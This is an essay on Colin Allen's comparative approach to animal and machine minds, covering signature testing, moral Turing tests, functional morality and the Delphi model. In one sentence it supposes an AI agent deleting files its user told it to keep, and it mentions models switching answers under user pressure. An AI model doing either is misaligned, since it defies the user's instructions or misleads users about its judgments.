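Others proposed the idea before Allen. Vonk (2020), in *Twenty years after folk physics for apes*, credits Daniel Povinelli's 2000 book on chimpanzees with teaching the field to look for mechanisms instead of successes. Alex Taylor, the 2022 paper's first author, called for signature testing in a 2014 review of whether making tools affects how intelligence evolves. The approach suits Allen's comparative program because researchers can compare a person, a parrot and a computer by the mistakes each one makes, without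 agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

Bastos and Taylor, who co-wrote the paper, had used the approach on kea, a New Zealand parrot. In *Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference* (2020), they tested whether the birds could judge odds. The kea first learned that a black token earned food and an orange one did not. Experimenters then drew tokens from jars with different mixtures, hid them in their hands, and let the bird choose between them. The kea took account of the proportion of black tokens. They also adjusted their choices when a barrier limited which tokens an experimenter could reach, and when an experimenter had shown a bias in sampling.

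Birds had to choose correctly in 17 of 20 trials, which a guessing bird would do about once in 780 attempts. According to *Giraffes make decisions based on statistical information*, kea needed 3.9 sessions on average to solve the first task, and one needed 11. Even with 11 attempts, a guessing bird would have about a 1.4 percent chance of passing. The tokens might also have shown between the experimenters' fingers. In an addendum published three months later, Bastos and Taylor report that coders reviewed the videos of all 720 trials. Both hands were visible in 432 of them, and in 10 of those the bird might have seen a color. That is a low rate, but the recordings could not rule out the problem in the other 288.

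All three signatures in this study are successes. Their combination provides the evidence, because a simple rule that works in one condition fails in another. For example, a bird that always preferred the jar with the most black tokens would ignore the barrier. A skeptic could propose a separate rule for each condition, but skeptics tend to propose such rules only after the results are in, as philosophers have objected to similar accounts of chimpanzees.

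The giraffes passed the first task in 1.2 sessions on average, much faster than the kea. Success testing would rank the giraffes higher, but it would not show whether the two species judge odds in the same way.

### When a machine errs like a person

Success at a task is especially weak evidence of how a machine works when people built the machine to succeed at it. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses an argument by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues about neural networks that recognize objects in images at least as well as people do. Many researchers inferred that the networks recognize objects in a similar way to people, but Bowers and colleagues find the evidence for this remarkably weak. Changes to an image that no person would notice can make a network's accuracy collapse.

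Robert Geirhos and colleagues looked for the source of such differences in a 2019 study that compared four networks with 97 people. They made images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. People mostly went by the shape, as children do when they learn a new word for an object, whereas the networks mostly went by the texture. The Register (2019) reports that when the researchers retrained a network on images whose textures they had replaced with random ones, it became more robust, but small, deliberate changes to an image could still fool it. Retraining had made the network more like people in one respect but left another inhuman error in place, so one shared bias is poor evidence that a machine and a person use the same process.

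Later studies cast doubt on the texture bias. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested networks more as psychologists test children, and found a preference for shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that images with conflicting shape and texture force a choice between the two cues and so do not measure how much a network relies on each. They suppressed shape, texture and color in turn, for both people and networks, and concluded that the networks have no inherent texture bias. Errors therefore need to be interpreted as carefully as successes, because a pattern of errors may result from the test rather than from the mind being tested.

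Voudouris and colleagues note that language models seemed bad at adding large numbers. Much of the trouble came from how the models receive text, in chunks that may contain several digits, and their arithmetic improved greatly when researchers reduced this problem. Like the dogs' trouble with the container, these errors were weak evidence about the ability being tested.

Recent benchmarks also show how hard it is to find behavioural signatures that distinguish a humanlike process from one that merely performs well. *CogArena* (2026) scores AI agents on 39 such signatures from ten psychological tasks. For 33 of them, the best way to do the task produces the same pattern that people show, so an agent could match people by performing well. The other six are biases or preferences that a capable agent might reasonably lack, and four of those concern moral choices.

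Biases that AI systems share with humans are hard to interpret. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes testing AI systems for human biases such as anchoring, the pull of an initial number on a later estimate, but warns that the mechanisms behind them differ from those in humans. A language model learns from text written by people who have these biases, so it could reproduce the results without the human mechanisms. The many-to-one problem therefore applies to errors as well as successes. A distinctive error narrows the range of possible mechanisms most when the system had no opportunity to copy it.

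Researchers also risk treating every unfamiliar error as proof that nothing intelligent is going on, when an error humans wouldn't make is evidence of a different process, which may still be a good one. Gilestro (2026), in *The Mimicry Trap How We Define Intelligence to Exclude Inconvenient Minds*, describes a recurring habit of conceding that an animal or machine has performed well and then dismissing the performance as imitation. Signature testing can avoid such dismissals if researchers decide in advance which errors would count for and against a hypothesis.

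### A model that changes its answer

Allen wrote his 1999 requirements for animals, so applying them to language models extends them beyond their original purpose. Language models often generate statements that they have made a mistake, but these are weak evidence that they have detected one, because their training text contains many similar statements by people.

Suppose a model sorts descriptions of 100 plants into trees and non-trees and gets 10 wrong. A user points out the 10 errors, and the model corrects them all. The model has not detected any of the errors itself. It also didn't need to work out the corrections, since with only two labels, switching was bound to give the right one. Even "Are you sure?" is a hint if the user asks it only after mistakes. Conformity under pressure from a user is one of the tendencies that *Machine Psychometrics* proposes to measure.

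A fairer test would be to ask the model to review all 100 answers without any hint. If it flagged 8 of the 10 wrong answers and only 4 of the 90 right ones, it would be detecting errors. If it flagged 8 of the wrong answers and 72 of the right ones, which is 80 percent of each, its corrections would show only a general tendency to change its answers.

External feedback complicates the distinction. A model that runs its program and reads an error message has learned of its mistake from outside, but so has a person who touches an object to check what they saw, and Allen counted that as doubting an appearance. The distinction depends on what prompted the check. A model that tests the one line it has reason to distrust comes closer to Allen's idea than one that reruns everything until the error messages stop.

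Allen also required the animal to discriminate better as a result of detecting its errors. A language model can use a correction for the rest of a conversation, but in most deployments the conversation does not change the network, so the next conversation starts with the same weaknesses. Developers can make the improvement last by training the model on its corrected answers. But if they used an answer key to pick out those answers, the improvement resulted from their error detection rather than the model's.

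## What Allen concludes about machine agency

In his work on machines, Allen mostly asks whether an artificial system can take right and wrong into account when it acts, and how engineers could make it better at this. As with intentionality, he breaks the question into capacities that a machine can have to a greater or lesser degree, rather than starting from a definition.

### The less moral of two

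In 2000 Allen, the ethicist Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*. Ethicists don't agree on a theory that engineers could check a machine against, so the three considered adapting the Turing test. In the simplest version, a judge discusses morality with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. This version rewards skill at giving reasons, though many people would care more about how the machine behaves. A judge could instead read paired descriptions of what a person and a machine did, with identifying details removed.

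A machine would fail both versions if it stood out by behaving better than people do. In the "comparative moral Turing test", the judge therefore says whether the person or the machine acted less morally. The machine passes if judges don't pick it significantly more often than the person.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of actions, each with one by a machine and one by a person, and rates the machine's action worse in 45 pairs and the person's worse in 55. The machine passes, even if its 45 worse actions include a few atrocities and the person's 55 are all white lies and broken appointments. Allen and his co-authors saw this problem and considered a stricter rule, under which the machine fails if the judge rates its action worse in any pair.

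*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) describes a test of this kind with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A representative sample of 299 American adults rated moral evaluations written by people and by the model, without knowing which were which. They rated the model's evaluations higher on almost every dimension. When they were then asked to identify the model's evaluations, they did better than chance. GPT-4 did well on the comparison but failed the version that required it to be indistinguishable from people, and the comparative test was meant to handle this kind of result. But the participants judged explanations rather than actions, and a model could explain very well why theft is wrong and still, when working as an agent, delete files that its user had told it to leave alone.

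The comparative test is also a success test, the kind Allen warns about in his later work on signature testing. It may be good enough for choosing a machine that behaves acceptably, but passing it would be poor evidence that the machine understands morality.

### Functional morality

*Moral Machines* places machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations. Allen (2010) explains in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* that a machine has "operational morality" if its designers have made most of the moral decisions in advance, which they can do when it works in a closed setting with few options. In a more open setting, they can't foresee every case, so the machine has to detect what is ethically relevant and choose accordingly. Wallach and Allen call this "functional morality", a limited capacity to take moral considerations into account that falls short of full moral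 agency. Allen doesn't intend these as sharp distinctions.

For example, a hospital drug cabinet that opens only when two nurses enter their codes has operational morality, because its designers foresaw the danger and built in a rule. A program that allocates a scarce drug would have some functional morality if it detected that waiting would harm one patient far more than the others and moved that patient up the list.

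Wallach and Allen did not want to prejudge what morality is or who has it. In the 1995 chapter, Allen had put off a definition because research might revise the concept. This time his reason was practical. Machines were already approving credit card payments, allocating hospital resources and guarding borders, and most had no way to take into account the harm they did. People with very different moral theories agree that it is wrong to stab the stranger in the next seat, so engineers can start work before philosophers settle on a theory. Allen says he is less concerned with whether a machine is "really" deciding than with whether it can weigh the factors that matter.

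Some critics objected that calling machines "agents" helps people give up responsibility for their own technology. Allen took this seriously, but suggested that the odd phrase "artificial moral agent" might make users wary of overestimating machines. That seems optimistic, since people readily credit machines with abilities they lack, as Allen himself has described.

Engineers could build functional morality in two ways. With a "top-down" approach, they write explicit moral rules into the machine. These rules can help explain a decision, but it is hard to make them specific enough for every case, and applying them may require more information than anyone could collect. With a "bottom-up" approach, the machine learns from examples. It can then respond to new situations, but often nobody can explain its responses.

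Allen favors a hybrid of training and principles. Training would give a robot sound first reactions, such as a sense of when it may borrow a tool without asking. The robot would then check the results against principles, and if it had harmed someone, it would retrain its reactions or revise the principles. This is close to the self-correction he had looked for in animals in 1999. In 2010 he called this a very hard problem and said it might be where the project "slides down the slope into science fiction".

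### Autonomy without self-government

In the spring of 2022, the Carnegie Council, an ethics organization, interviewed Allen for a podcast that Wallach co-hosted. Some philosophers had objected to the word "autonomy" in *Moral Machines* because, in the Kantian tradition, it means a reflective, self-aware freedom to act on one's own reasons. Allen agreed that machines lack this freedom. He had used the word to mean that they act without anyone supervising each decision. Small children need close supervision, but companies release systems whose output drives decisions that nobody checks.

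In this sense, autonomy depends on the machine's situation as well as its abilities. A loan program becomes more autonomous when bank staff stop reviewing its decisions, even though the program hasn't changed. The term is therefore useful for deciding where safeguards are needed, but this kind of autonomy isn't evidence of a mind.

Wallach and Allen disagree about whether anyone could ever build a full moral agent. They wrote the book by consensus and left out most of this disagreement, and several readers later told Allen they regretted the omission. Wallach describes Allen as a kind of functionalist, someone who defines mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of. On that view, a moral machine should be possible in principle. Wallach doubts that computers can have some of the higher capacities that refined moral judgment requires.

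Allen told the Carnegie Council that he is more optimistic than Wallach and "more deflationary" about those capacities, meaning he finds them less mysterious. He had treated Searle's "awareness" the same way in 1995. But he admits that nobody understands the capacities Wallach has in mind well enough to implement them. Wallach can therefore reply that Allen has only promised an explanation, to which Allen can answer that Wallach hasn't shown one to be impossible.

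Allen's forecasts are similarly mixed. In 2010 he said he strongly expected his grandchildren or great-grandchildren to be surrounded by robots that could do anything a person can. In *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), he called machines that follow moral principles a remote prospect and said he was skeptical of the "Singularity", a predicted moment when machine intelligence suddenly surpasses human intelligence. The two statements are compatible if he expected slow progress.

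### Who learned to draw

Allen and Wallach took Deborah Johnson's criticism of their book more seriously than the others. Johnson, who writes on the ethics of computing, asked why they focused on autonomy at all. People and machines work together in what she calls sociotechnical systems, where people often set the agenda and give the machines their roles. She thought researchers should ask how to arrange the whole system so that it reaches acceptable decisions. In a 2011 reply to their critics, Allen and Wallach conceded that the book had not addressed this.

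Allen told the Carnegie Council that he doesn't go as far as Johnson, because he still considers better machines a big part of the solution. But he had noticed that when people and machines interact, it is the people who adapt, often without realizing it. His example is a Google game in which players drew a given word and a neural network guessed what the drawing showed. The program didn't learn during play, but a friend told him it was amazing because it got better while she used it. After each round it showed her some drawings that it had classified correctly, and she began to draw more like them.

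She had seen a real improvement but wrongly credited it to the machine. She could have checked this by giving the program her earliest drawings again. If it still failed on the ones it had failed on before, the improvement was hers. Clever Hans's owner made a similar mistake about his horse.

The example supports Johnson's view that the player and program together are often the right thing to study. Someone who compared the program's scores with a parrot's would partly be measuring the player. But to discover which of them had learned, a researcher has to test the player and the program separately, as Allen's comparative approach requires. A designer who wants good decisions can follow Johnson and improve the whole arrangement, but still needs to know what the machine contributes.

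### Delphi and the violent potatoes

Delphi was a language model that gave moral verdicts on situations users typed in. The Allen Institute for AI, set up by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, released it in 2021, though Wallach credits it to OpenAI in the interview. Its developers had trained it partly on people's moral judgments, and it answered with one of a few dozen verdicts, such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay".

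Users soon found that single words could distort Delphi's answers. It rated mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong, but genocide as acceptable if it saved a certain number of people. Allen gave Delphi a description of a system like itself and easily got the answer that releasing such a system was unacceptable. The developers added warnings that Delphi was an experiment and not a source of advice.

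The potato examples are better evidence than a count of errors would be, because they suggest that Delphi was reacting to a word rather than to the situation. This is the kind of conclusion signature testing is meant to reach. But people were looking for failures, so the examples don't show how often Delphi went wrong in ordinary use.

Allen told the Carnegie Council that the developers had rejected the top-down approach because philosophers had made no progress with it for centuries, and had then built a purely bottom-up system without considering a hybrid. He also thought they should have foreseen the offensive answers, since users had provoked such output from Microsoft's chatbot Tay years before. With Brett Karlan, then his postdoctoral researcher, he had begun to study what he calls wisdom about machines, an understanding of the limits of one's own knowledge. He pointed out that pilots,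 unlike Tesla drivers, have to train for failures in simulators. He also suggested occasionally surprising users so that they notice what they don't understand. He was now asking people to detect their own errors, a capacity he had earlier looked for in animals and hoped to see in machines.

### "Fundamentally dumb"

In the same interview, Allen said that machines "remain fundamentally dumb". He was speaking in the spring of 2022, about half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One of his examples was GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which rambled and contradicted itself if left to run and could not recognize that it had done so. He also said that general intelligence would require staying on task through interruptions and noticing when an interruption was relevant to the task. He said nobody yet had any idea how to implement this fully.

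Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that in a Turing test there in March 2025, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they identified actual humans as human. Four scholars at the university, including the philosopher David Danks, have since argued that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Allen would have reason to discount the Turing test because it measures success. But language models now work as agents on software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they test their code and find and fix its faults. This bears directly on what he said GPT-3 could not do, so his 2022 description no longer fits the best systems. People do still adapt to them, for example by learning which wordings get good answers.

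### Showing joy and having it

Allen's more recent doubts about machines concern emotion. In *Appearance or Reality*, a talk he first gave in March 2024, Allen (2024) argues that human-level intelligence probably depends on emotions rather than just existing despite them. Commercial systems can detect emotions in faces and text, though less well than their marketing suggests, and some people attribute emotions to programs that generate text or images. Allen says that neither ability amounts to having emotions. He thinks establishing whether intelligence needs emotions will take conceptual, theoretical and experimental work, and he questions whether doing that work would be wise.

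Allen warned in 2010 about Kismet, a robot that looked sad when it detected a sad face. A lonely person might assume that it felt more empathy than it did. But he thought that functional morality requires a robot to detect people's feelings, since their anger is a reason for it to reconsider what it has just done. A machine could therefore use emotional information well without feeling anything.

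In *Beaver Behavior and Bird Brains*, an episode of the Templeton Ideas Podcast released on December 4, 2025, Allen says that current AI systems are "nothing like how animals work". A language model does nothing until someone prompts it, then produces an answer and stops. It doesn't have to secure its own power, whereas even a bacterium has to keep itself alive. Some scientists think that feeling began with organisms detecting that something was wrong inside them. Allen concludes that a language model has no use for feelings because it has no needs to satisfy.

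Part of this is now out of date, because many models run as agents that continue for hours after one instruction, choosing their own next steps. But a person still sets the task, and the model doesn't have to keep itself in existence, so Allen's point about needs still holds. That point concerns feelings, however, and doesn't show that a language model has no states that are about something. On the control account from his 1995 chapter, a thermostat's coil is about the temperature even though a thermostat has no needs.

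Allen objects only to the design of present systems, whereas Searle ruled out every program. An engineer could try to build a system that had to maintain itself. Such a machine still might not feel anything, because having needs might be necessary for feeling but not sufficient.

Allen's research on animal joy suggests how to look for more than an outward display. In the "windfall" experiments, a kea that has been earning sunflower seeds unexpectedly gets peanut butter. The researchers record its immediate reaction, but they also want to know whether the windfall makes the bird more optimistic about an ambiguous signal in a later test or changes how it treats other birds. When they withheld an expected reward, kea knocked over the apparatus. Allen told Templeton Foundation listeners that he wants to characterize a set of such effects because a single response is not enough.

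Researchers could run a similar test on a language model by giving it an unexpected success and looking for changes in unrelated choices. But a language model, unlike a kea, has learned from many stories in which happy people take more chances, so it could reproduce the pattern without feeling any joy.

### How much the method explains

Allen gives little support to the idea that his work on animals led to his views on machines. He told the Carnegie Council that because people build machines partly in their own image, "that comparative project comes through again". But he said he had kept the two subjects apart and done no explicit work on the connection. In 2010 he had also said that they began as separate projects. The 2000 paper came about because, after he had worked on logic software, an AI journal invited him to write about anything he liked. While looking for a topic, he came across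 a remark in which an AI pioneer asked for philosophers' help in making machines behave ethically.

His recollection leaves out the 1995 chapter, which compares animals with computers throughout. He was probably thinking of machine ethics, which the chapter doesn't discuss. Still, the chapter shows that he had a method for comparing machines with animals five years before he wrote about machine morality.

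The method explains some of his later views better than others. When he complained that GPT-3 could not recognize its own contradictions, he was applying a test he had developed for animals, and his remarks on needs compare machines directly with organisms. His interest in functional morality has a simpler explanation, since any engineer who wanted safer machines soon would have reason to avoid arguments about full moral agency. When Wallach asked what animal research could contribute to building AI, Allen's short answer was that not much is transferable, partly because researchers on animal cognition haven't settled what they should be comparing. Even "working memory" might mean a store with a few slots or, as he now thinks, an ability to keep to a task and return to it after distractions.

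Other philosophers reject definitions as a starting point and are far more willing to attribute minds to machines. One book-length defense of AI minds from 2025 starts with ordinary descriptions, such as that a language model answers questions and makes suggestions, and argues that they are literally true. Answering a question normally requires knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and acting requires intentions, so a model that really does these things has the corresponding mental states. The book-length defense rejects starting with facts about how a model works, such as that it predicts the next word.

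Allen also begins with the cases people ordinarily recognize, as chemists began with what people called gold, but he expects researchers to reject some of them. His friend's remark that the drawing program was getting better was an ordinary description, but a fact about how the program worked showed that the remark was false. A defender of ordinary practice could reply that ordinary people also withdraw such remarks when they learn more, and that nobody has found a comparable fact about language models. Allen thinks their lack of needs rules out feelings, but he has not identified a fact that would rule out belief.
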